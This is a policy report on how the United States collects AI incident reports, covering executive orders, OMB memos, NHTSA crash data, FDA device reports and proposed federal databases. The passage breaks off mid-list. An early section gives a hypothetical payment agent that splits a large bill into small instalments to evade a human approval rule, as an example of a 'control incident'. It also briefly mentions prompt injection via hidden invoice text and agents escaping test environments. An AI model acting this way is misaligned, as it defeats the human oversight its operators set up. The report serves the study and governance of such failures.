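# Reporting AI incidents in the United States: one federal system or separate agencies

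## What an AI incident report is, and what federal rules asked for from 2023 to 2025

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under broader definitions, could have caused it. The report goes to a body outside the organization where the event took place. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had this kind of reporting. Such reports can help others avoid the same failure and help a regulator hold someone responsible.

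In the United States, federal law requires AI incident reports only in some fields, and they go to the agency for each field. For instance, companies report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the road safety regulator and certain injuries from medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration. General-purpose AI, meaning a model that people can use for many tasks in many fields, has no regulator of its own. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that as of July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for it. Some researchers, advocates and members of Congress want one federal body to receive AI incident reports from every field, or at least one common set of rules. Others would leave incident reporting to existing regulators.

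### Incidents, near-misses and control incidents

"AI incident" has no settled definition. Wei and Heim use "incident" for events that caused harm and for events that could have caused harm but did not, which they call near misses. They call a flaw that exists in a system before any such event a hazard, not an incident.

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced a narrower term, "control incident", in guidance on AI agents, which are systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal. The guidance is titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026); "super intelligence" is the current administration's name for all AI. It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant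 uninstructed actions that breach the operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether those limits define the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The event can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. The guidance defines a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

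Suppose a wholesaler has an AI agent pay its suppliers, with a rule that a clerk must approve any payment above $500. A bill for $4,000 arrives while the clerk is away, and the agent pays it in eight instalments of $500. This is a control incident, because the agent, without being told to, got around the rule that kept a human in charge of large payments. It would have been a near-miss if monitoring software had stopped the agent after it planned the instalments but before it sent any. If a thief instead broke into the wholesaler's server and copied the suppliers' bank details, that would be a cybersecurity incident, because the thief targeted the server and its data and the agent did nothing.

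One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. If the agent had broken into the bank's computers to get the bill paid, the control incident would have caused a cybersecurity incident. The definition of a control incident also leaves out some serious failures. For example, a thief might hide text in an invoice that directs the agent to pay a false account, which is known as prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA count such a payment as instructed because an adversary directed it, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident, however much money is lost. A law that required reports only of control incidents might therefore not cover it.

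"Near miss" is ambiguous for a related reason. Under the federal guidance, an agent that escapes its test environment without harming anyone has had a full control incident, while Wei and Heim would call the same event a near miss. Anyone drafting a reporting rule has to decide whether a near miss means nearly causing harm or nearly losing control. All ten practices in the federal guidance are voluntary, including the one on notifying government.

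### Three designs and five jobs

Under agency-by-agency reporting, each sectoral regulator (an agency responsible for one field, such as road safety) sets the reporting rules and receives the reports for its own field. A central repository is one federal database that holds AI incident reports from all fields. In a federated framework, one federal authority sets minimum reporting rules, which separate agencies adapt and apply. This last definition follows Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which would also let bodies outside government apply the rules.

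A reporting system involves at least five jobs: setting the form (what a report must contain and when it is due), receiving reports, storing them, investigating serious cases, and possibly penalizing the company at fault. The three designs do not assign all of them. Congress could centralize any one of these jobs and leave the rest where they are. A central repository requires only common storage, since agencies could keep receiving reports and forward copies. A federated framework requires only that agencies' forms share a common core.

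Aviation already divides the work in this way. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers, including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. Its database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife gets most of its reports from one central system, but research cited by Wei and Heim found that at least ten other systems also contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the database and added detail to another 7 percent that had also come from elsewhere. The same research estimated that 91 percent of such collisions reached the agency. An AI database is unlikely to match that rate, because a bird strike is much easier to recognize than most AI failures, but the case is still good evidence that one database can combine reports from many channels.

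There are reasons to separate some of these jobs. CSET proposes that an independent agency investigate significant incidents to find root causes and recommend safety measures. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom aim at both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. A company has little reason to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them.

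Wei and Heim drew on nine safety-critical industries and sorted the choices into seven dimensions: the policy goal; who submits and who receives reports; the type of incident (safety, rights or security); how far the risk has materialized, from hazard to harm; whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory; whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous; and what the recipient does after getting a report, from sharing information to taking regulatory action. The argument over one federal system or many is largely about who receives the reports, so settling it would leave most of the other choices open.

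### Executive Order 14110

Members of Congress proposed voluntary AI incident reporting through NIST, but Wei and Heim found none of these proposals enacted by July 2025. The government-wide rules came from the White House. The broadest was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Two of its sections concern reporting, and one is easy to mistake for an incident rule.

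That one is section 4.2. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Secretary of Commerce was to use the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defense, to require continuing reports from companies that developed "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These were broadly trained models of at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Developers had to tell the government about:

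- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model weights, the numbers that determine what a model produces, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the measures taken in response.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

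Section 4.2 required developers to report information because of a model's scale and potential, whether or not anything had gone wrong, so it was not incident reporting. The list of required information did not mention harm that a model caused once it was in use. A red-team result might reveal a dangerous flaw, but Wei and Heim would call that a hazard, not an incident. A model below the threshold did not bring its developer under the interim rule, even if it injured people.

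Section 8 came much closer. It gave the Department of Health and Human Services a year to set up an AI safety program with patient safety organizations, federally listed bodies that work with health providers voluntarily. The program was to establish a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI, and to write specifications for a central repository to track incidents in which those errors harmed patients or caregivers, including through bias or discrimination. The department was then to analyze the data and send recommendations to health providers.

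This part of the order outlined a real incident reporting system, but it asked only for specifications, not a working database, and did not require hospitals to report anything. The repository would have been central only for medicine. For AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure, the order created a board at the Department of Homeland Security to advise on incident response, but did not assign it a role in collecting reports.

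### The two OMB memos of 2024

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management policy for federal agencies, including their own use of AI. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, memo M-24-10 from OMB director Shalanda Young (March 2024), required agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. Starting with the 2024 list, they had to mark the uses that affected people's safety or rights and explain how they were managing the risks. The Defense Department did not have to list individual uses but had to report overall figures, and the memo exempted the intelligence agencies from the list. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a required safeguard for a particular system but had to tell OMB within 30 days.

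None of this was incident reporting. An inventory entry might show that a benefits office uses a model to flag fraud, but not that three hundred families wrongly lost their benefits in May because of the model's errors. M-24-10 required agencies to monitor systems that affected safety or rights, to reduce new risks as they appeared, and to stop using a system whose risks stayed unacceptably high. But it did not require them to report harmful events to OMB or any other body. It mentions AI incidents only once, where it lists responding to them among the subjects on which an interagency council was to share lessons.

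The companion memo on purchasing, M-24-18 of September 2024, reached vendors through their contracts. Young (2024), in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, told agencies buying AI that affects rights or safety to include, "to the greatest extent practicable", a contract term requiring vendors to have a process for disclosing serious incidents and malfunctions. Vendors had to disclose these to the agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, or in a time suited to its severity. Examples included loss of life, damage to property and the failure of an agency's mission. This duty added to existing rules for cybersecurity incidents and breaches of personal data, and agencies had until December 1, 2024 to bring existing contracts into line.

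Oddly, another passage of the purchasing memo refers to incident reporting as one of the requirements of M-24-10, where no such requirement appears.

The 72-hour term was the closest thing to a government-wide AI incident rule in these years, but it covered only what the government bought. A vendor that sold the same model to a bank did not have to report under the memo when the bank's copy failed. Each agency decided what counted as serious, so a company with ten federal customers could face ten definitions, although the memo encouraged agencies to harmonize them. Reports went to the agency that had bought the system. The memo created no central store of incident reports, but a council of chief AI officers was to consider pooling information about problems found in purchased AI.

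### Revocation and replacement

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation removed the basis for both the filings to Commerce and the health program. The OMB memos stayed in effect for another ten weeks. Order 14179, issued on January 23, directed OMB to revise M-24-10, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), and OMB replaced both memos on April 3.

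M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 but kept much of it. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memo's text in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, retains the chief AI officers, the yearly inventory and the published compliance plans. It also retains minimum safeguards, but applies them to a single category of "high-impact" AI instead of the older memo's separate categories for safety and rights. Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system if they cannot adequately control its risks.

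OMB's new director, Russell Vought (2025), issued M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which rescinded and replaced all of M-24-18, the purchasing memo that contained the 72-hour instruction. Under the new memo, agencies still had to judge before a purchase whether a system was likely to have high-impact uses, and vendors still could not train commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The memo also ordered a shared online repository of knowledge about purchasing, such as standard contract clauses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) promoted the new approach as one that "removes burdensome agency reporting requirements". The new rules applied to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memo, and to renewals after that point.

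Both memos appear to have remained in place into 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* (2026) describes M-25-21 as the guidance that superseded M-24-10. The OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of national AI policies, still listed M-25-22 in May.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), partly succeeds Executive Order 14110. The Congressional Research Service finds some of its tasks similar to those in the 2023 order. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order required filings from developers, but the new order's cybersecurity provisions aim at voluntary oversight of the most advanced models and do not require licensing or clearance before release.

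## How agency-by-agency reporting works: car crashes and medical devices

Two federal agencies already run mandatory reporting systems that cover some AI products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports of crashes involving automated driving, under an order written for that technology. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, under a rule that predates most medical AI. Both agencies can penalize companies that fail to report and can order recalls.

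### Who must report a crash, and when

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 on June 29, 2021. It did not need a new law, because the vehicle safety statute already let it "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports" (NHTSA, *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2021). The order binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of driving technology such as Nvidia and Mobileye. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

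The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully attentive.

A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30 seconds give a driver time to take over, so a system that hands back control just before a collision still counts. The company's deadline runs from when it has notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. An unverified allegation is enough, because NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh.

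On the form, the company identifies the vehicle and describes the road, what the vehicle hit, the damage and the worst alleged injury. The company also states whether the system was engaged and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its designers intended, and describes in free text what happened before, during and after the crash.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) loosened many of the original requirements from June 16, 2025:

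| | 2021 order | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day after notice, with an update on day ten | Five days after notice, with later updates only for material new information |
| Serious crashes, both technologies | Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, tow-away, or any involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user; tow-aways count only for automated driving systems |
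| Other crashes of automated driving systems | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Months without a reportable crash | Company must file a report confirming this | No report |
| Several listed companies connected to one crash | Each reports | One report is enough, unless another company has materially different information |

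Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of a robotaxi, the robotaxi brakes, and the car behind bumps into it. Under the 2021 order, the operator would have had one day to report this crash, because the cyclist contributed to it. Today, the operator does not have to report it if the damage is under $1,000 and nobody goes to the hospital. NHTSA says it made the change because, in thousands of reports since 2021, minor collisions seldom gave it anything to act on.

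A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue to obtain the missing information.

NHTSA reviewed the system again in 2026 and left it unchanged. Most of the fourteen comments it received supported renewal but asked for changes. In May, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explained why the agency declined to make those changes. It said that reports of near-misses would add to the burden on companies and that independent verification would delay reports. It also said that mileage figures would change the purpose of the program, which NHTSA describes as an early-warning mechanism and not a way to compare companies.

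The order lasts three years from April 2025, so it will lapse in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it or replaces it with a permanent regulation. When the order was still due to expire in April 2026, NHTSA announced that it would propose such a regulation, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. In May 2026, NHTSA still described the proposal as planned.

### Why report counts are not crash rates

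NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,400 on automated driving systems, not counting updates. The Level 2 estimate matches what it has received under the 2025 criteria. The program started much smaller. By May 15, 2022, after ten and a half months, NHTSA had reports of 392 Level 2 crashes and 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems.

The reporting burden on companies looks modest. At NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report, the whole industry spends about 19,200 hours a year on reporting, roughly the working time of ten full-time employees. The previous version of the system took an estimated 31,300 hours.

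These counts do not show how often automated vehicles crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data each month, explains that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. A company may report more crashes simply because its vehicles drove more miles.

Companies also differ in what share of their crashes they learn about. Some receive data from their cars automatically, while others depend on owners to tell them about a crash and that the system was on. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. The first learns of 95 through automatic data, and the second learns of 30 from its customers. The second carmaker would appear about three times as safe in the public data.

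Automatic data has gaps too. Senator Markey's office warned in a letter that the data may undercount some of the worst crashes, because a car whose communication equipment is destroyed in a crash may send the manufacturer nothing. The manufacturer would still have to report such a crash if it learned of it another way.

Researchers can calculate crash rates for some fleets, but only with outside data and a lot of work. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, combined the federal reports with mileage figures from the robotaxi company Waymo and the Federal Highway Administration. State records of human drivers' crashes include only those that police recorded, so to make a fair comparison, the researchers read the narratives of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

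Only 22 percent of highly automated vehicles' crash involvements met or might have met that standard. On this basis, Waymo's driverless vehicles had a crash rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. This result applies only to the vehicles studied. The raw count can mislead because most of the reported crashes were too minor to appear in the human drivers' records. The researchers warn that reading narratives by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow, and they call for better national data on crashes and mileage.

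The public cannot always read the narratives, because companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the narrative, the name of the automation version, and whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions. NHTSA withholds a properly claimed field until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported renewing the program but objected that it allows companies to redact potentially critical details. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three deadly crashes based on redacted federal records.

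NHTSA says federal law bars it from sharing the confidential information with third parties, including state governments. Anyone designing a shared database of AI incidents would have to decide who may see such information.

### What NHTSA does with the reports

Crash reports have led to investigations. In October 2024, they prompted NHTSA to examine whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, failed to detect when poor visibility was affecting it and to warn the driver properly. The preliminary investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and ran until March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

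Avride's case moved faster. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin in which vehicles from Avride, a smaller developer of automated driving systems, changed lanes into other traffic, failed to slow for stopped vehicles or hit objects partly blocking the lane. The only reported injury was minor and needed no hospital treatment. NHTSA opened its investigation on May 6, 2026, and by August 20 Avride had filed a recall of 223 vehicles to correct how they changed lanes and merged. NHTSA would probably have missed this pattern under a rule that required reports only of deaths and hospital visits.

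NHTSA also checks whether companies follow its reporting rules. In August 2025 it opened an audit of Tesla, which had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). In October, NHTSA (2025) wrote to the company to request information about its compliance.

However, the order covers only crashes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody, the order does not require its operator to report it, even though the same behavior could kill a child. NHTSA can still learn of such events from complaints and news stories and investigate them. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after its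 cars drove through construction zones at speed. NHTSA is now developing separate standards for how automated vehicles must behave on the road and hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends.

### What Cruise left out

The best-known failure of the system involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

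Cruise's one-day report to NHTSA and its ten-day update both described the collision but omitted the dragging. The dragging was the most important fact for a safety regulator because the robotaxi's own software had moved the vehicle again with a person underneath, whereas a human driver had caused the first impact.

The omission became public on October 24, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles. The department said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended when the robotaxi stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another government agency. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the full video. In November, the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision.

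The penalties came about a year later. In September 2024, Cruise agreed in a consent order with NHTSA to pay $1.5 million and accept closer supervision of its reporting. In November, it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

The duty to report had legal force in this case because the company could be punished for the omission itself, whatever caused the crash. But regulators could not tell from the form what the company had chosen to leave out, and they needed video and contact between agencies to get the full account. NHTSA still does not independently verify reports as they arrive, though it compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints to check whether companies are reporting what they should.

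### How the FDA's device rule works

The FDA's rule, Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, was issued under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and applies to medical devices of every kind, from infusion pumps to software that reads scans. It binds all device manufacturers and importers, as well as "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes, whereas NHTSA's order binds only the companies it names. Doctors' offices are exempt from the FDA's rule, though doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

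A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The FDA therefore requires reports of some events that Wei and Heim would call near misses, while NHTSA has declined to require such reports.

Medical device manufacturers normally have 30 calendar days to report to the FDA. The limit falls to five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they do not know who made the device.

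Suppose a hospital's software misses a bleed on a brain scan and the patient dies. If the hospital suspects that the software contributed, it must tell the FDA and the manufacturer, and the manufacturer must file its own report. Hearing from two organizations with different interests gives the FDA some protection against an omission like Cruise's, but both reports depend on someone at the hospital connecting the death with the software.

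The reporter describes the event and the patient, identifies the device, and selects codes for the problem and its outcome. The manufacturer adds the results of its own evaluation. Filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm. The FDA removes patients' identities and other protected information, then publishes the reports in a searchable database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). As with the crash data, nobody can calculate a failure rate from MAUDE alone, because it does not record how often people use each device.

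The FDA can follow up by asking for more information, inspecting a factory or ordering a manufacturer to study a device already on the market. It can order a recall when a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the recall and enforcement powers of the FDA and NHTSA already cover products that contain AI. They argue that regulators often have the tools they need but lack information about where the risks arise.

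### What the database shows about AI devices

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Boris Babic and colleagues tested how well MAUDE supplies that information. They looked for reports linked to AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 to 2023. They found about 940 reports for more than 800 devices, and fewer than five products accounted for over 98 percent of the reports.

Most AI devices therefore had no reports at all. Some may be very safe or little used, but faults in AI devices are also easy to miss. A nurse can see that a pump has stopped, but if software overlooks a small tumor, the doctor may overlook it too, and when the cancer appears a year later, people may not suspect the software.

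Babic and colleagues argue that the reporting system does not suit the ways AI goes wrong. A device can run exactly as built and still make more errors when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. Its accuracy can also decline over time as the link between the data and the disease changes, a problem called concept drift. Some models give different answers to nearly identical inputs.

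Any of these faults would be hard to detect from a single report. Suppose software misses 4 percent of fractures in one hospital and 9 percent in another. Each missed fracture looks like an ordinary mistake, and only a comparison of many patients would reveal the problem. The repository planned under Executive Order 14110 might have helped by giving hospitals a common way to identify such errors, but collecting more individual reports would still not have provided the error rates.

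### Faults that cross fields

Specialist agencies have clear advantages in handling incident reports. NHTSA staff know why the last 30 seconds before a crash matter, and FDA staff can judge whether a malfunction would endanger a patient if it happened again. Each agency can also bring about a recall when its reports show a pattern, which a database without a regulator's authority could not do.

But each system classifies events by product, and one AI model can be part of many products. Suppose a developer updates a vision model and the new version often misses small objects in dim images. One customer uses the model in delivery vehicles and another in software that reads X-rays. A vehicle hits a dog at dusk, and a clinic overlooks a hairline fracture. The carmaker reports the name of its driving system to NHTSA, and the clinic's supplier reports the name of its X-ray software to the FDA.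 Neither has to name the model in its product, so someone who read both reports might not see the connection. Putting both reports in one database would not solve this unless companies also had to report the model and its version.

NHTSA's system used to come closer to tracking shared components. Its order applies to suppliers as well as carmakers, and until June 2025 a software supplier had to report a crash even if the carmaker had already reported it, so crashes in different makes of car could appear under the supplier's name. Now one report is usually enough, which saves work but makes shared software harder to trace in the public data.

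Many AI products fall outside both systems. FDA rules depend largely on a product's intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot that tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a common drug usually does not count as a medical device. If an AI agent deletes a company's records, neither agency has reason to receive a report. Gailmard and colleagues describe the information regulators get from existing disclosure rules, including NHTSA's, as fragmented and often superficial.

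## Proposals for a central or common federal system

### Common rules: the CSET framework

Agency reports could reveal a fault that occurs in several fields only if the agencies recorded the same facts in the same way. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a CSET paper, Dixon and Frase (2024) studied how health care, transport and cybersecurity collect incident reports. They concluded that separate rules for each state or field would probably produce data too inconsistent to combine. In health care, voluntary reporting had left incidents out and produced figures that researchers could not compare.

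Two public databases of AI incidents are also hard to compare because they sort harms into different categories. By September 2023, the AI Incident Database held 547 incidents, mostly from news stories. The other database, AIAAIC, held more than 1,100 incidents and controversies.

Dixon and Frase propose a federated framework with three channels:

- **Mandatory reporting:** companies must report certain kinds of incident, usually to a government agency.
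- **Voluntary reporting:** organizations and individuals can report incidents that the mandatory rules leave out.
- **Citizen reporting:** members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups can report harm they have experienced or found.

The framework proposes common rules but does not require a single receiver. Reports could go to an agency, a professional association or an oversight body, as long as it is independent of the company. NHTSA could keep receiving crash reports and the FDA could keep receiving device reports, on forms that share a core set of fields. The framework alone does not determine who would receive a report about a general-purpose chatbot, which has no regulator.

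Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, listed nine components for the shared core. The table gives all nine, with a sample report on an invented case in which a landlord in Duluth uses an AI agent to sort repair requests. After an update, the agent closes new complaints about cold radiators as duplicates of an old one, and thirty-one apartments go without heat for two days in January.

| Component | What it records | Sample entry |
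|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss | Incident |
| Type of harm | Physical; environmental; economic and financial; reputational; public interest; human and fundamental rights; psychological | Physical: one tenant in the hospital with hypothermia. Financial: tenants paid for heaters and hotels |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors; other factors | Technical: the updated agent mistook new requests for duplicates. Other: staff checked closed requests only once a week |
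| Severity factors | Remediability (whether the victims can recover what they lost); level of severity; distribution of harm; exposed population size; duration; optionality (whether people could challenge or avoid the system's output); frequency | The tenant recovered; one serious injury; older tenants worst affected; 52 people; two days; tenants had no way to reach a person; first known case |
| Technical information | AI system card; AI model card; datasheet on the training data | Vendor's system card; developer's model card, with the model's name and version; datasheet to follow |
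| Context and circumstances | Goals and purpose; sector; start and end dates; location; reporter; existing safeguards and policies | Sorting repair requests; housing; January 10–12; Duluth, Minnesota; the landlord; weekly check of closed requests |
| Entities and individuals | AI actors; affected stakeholders | Model developer, software vendor and landlord; tenants, who used the system to request repairs |
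| Incident response | Steps taken to limit or end the harm | Landlord turned off the agent, reopened every request and sent plumbers |
| Ethical impact | Assessment using a UNESCO tool or the OECD's AI principles | Tenants in urgent need depended on a system with no human backup |

The technical information would help most with faults in shared models. In the earlier example, a carmaker and an X-ray software supplier unknowingly used the same faulty vision model. If both had attached its model card to their reports, someone who read the two reports could have seen that they involved the same model.

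But the landlord might not have any of these documents, because the software vendor and the model's developer hold them. Dixon and Frase expect a first report to lack some facts. This is one reason they want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. In Duluth, investigators could find out why the weekly check seemed sufficient and whether other landlords' tenants also lost heat. Dixon and Frase also suggest exploring an AI equivalent of the flight recorder, which would save technical data from the moment of failure, though they expect companies to worry about trade secrets.

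The gap these proposals are meant to fill still exists. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that even the European Union's mandatory system does not require an independent external investigation.

Dixon and Frase would make near misses reportable. Their example is an automated car running a stop sign at an empty intersection, an event that NHTSA's order does not cover. Reporting hazards would be voluntary, partly because too many reports about possible risks could overwhelm the system.

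The form does not include a severity scale, which Dixon and Frase leave to later work. Like the crash data and MAUDE, the reports alone would not be enough to calculate failure rates.

### A NIST database or a voluntary hub

Other proposals from 2024 would give NIST a larger role. In *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro asked Congress to have NIST's AI Safety Institute build a national incident database. Many reports would still go to existing agencies. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission would keep its own recall database but record whether AI had made a product unsafe. NIST would standardize and combine the agencies' records. Castro wanted a second database for vulnerabilities in AI models, similar to the public list of software vulnerabilities that security teams already use.

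In *Message Incoming*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) prefer a new national hub that would receive reports directly. Robusto argues for the same hub in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

| | Federated framework | NIST database | Voluntary hub |
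|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Any suitable independent body | Existing agencies in many cases; NIST combines the data | One hub, probably at NIST |
| Is reporting compulsory? | For some incidents | Left open | No |
| Scope | Incidents and near misses; hazards voluntarily | Incidents with tangible harm; vulnerabilities in a separate database | Incidents and hazards in any field |
| Confidentiality | Adapted to each field | Left open | Only government sees sensitive system details; reporters can hide their identity from everyone except hub staff |

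The hub's supporters chose NIST partly because it cannot punish anyone. Similarly, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes directly to their regulator. Croxton and colleagues would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and give contributors earlier or fuller access to the hub's data. They estimate the cost at $10–25 million a year.

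The weakness of this design is that companies can choose not to report. Confidentiality makes reporting less risky, but a developer may still see little to gain from disclosing an embarrassing failure that nobody else has noticed. The hub would probably receive more information from companies that already take safety seriously than from others. The Future Society, another nonprofit, proposes a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting, which could reduce this bias.

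An agency that collects and analyzes incident reports could also help developers improve their security and safety procedures. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends this for incidents that bear on national security, which developers would report to a government agency.

Congress considered milder versions of these ideas. In the Secure AI Act of 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a public database of AI safety and security incidents. The House's AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have required only a report on setting up an incident database, Robusto explains. The House science committee approved the bill on September 25, 2024, but it did not become law.

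A 2026 bill with a similar name focuses on flaws. In June, Representative Deborah Ross offered a new text of the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), H.R. 9333. It would have NIST set up a voluntary national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. The bill defines a flaw as a condition or behavior that allows a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if nobody has been harmed. Wei and Heim would call most of these flaws hazards.

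The bill would require much less for incidents. NIST would bring together companies, researchers and agencies to consider a voluntary process and judge whether it would be worth the cost. NIST would have up to three years after the law's enactment to report to Congress on the whole program.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Three texts from summer 2026 would make some reporting mandatory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first on June 4 as a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of three events:

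- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out;
- a model's risk-mitigation measures fail;
- the developer loses control of the model.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold Executive Order 14110 used. Developers would have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal center that works with AI companies on standards and testing. They would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

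The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years and give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The override would give companies more uniform rules but take away some of the states' power to set stricter ones.

### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on June 25. It would make the Secretary of Commerce the receiver of reports on the most dangerous models. The bill does not set a computing threshold. Instead, Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of the following had occurred:

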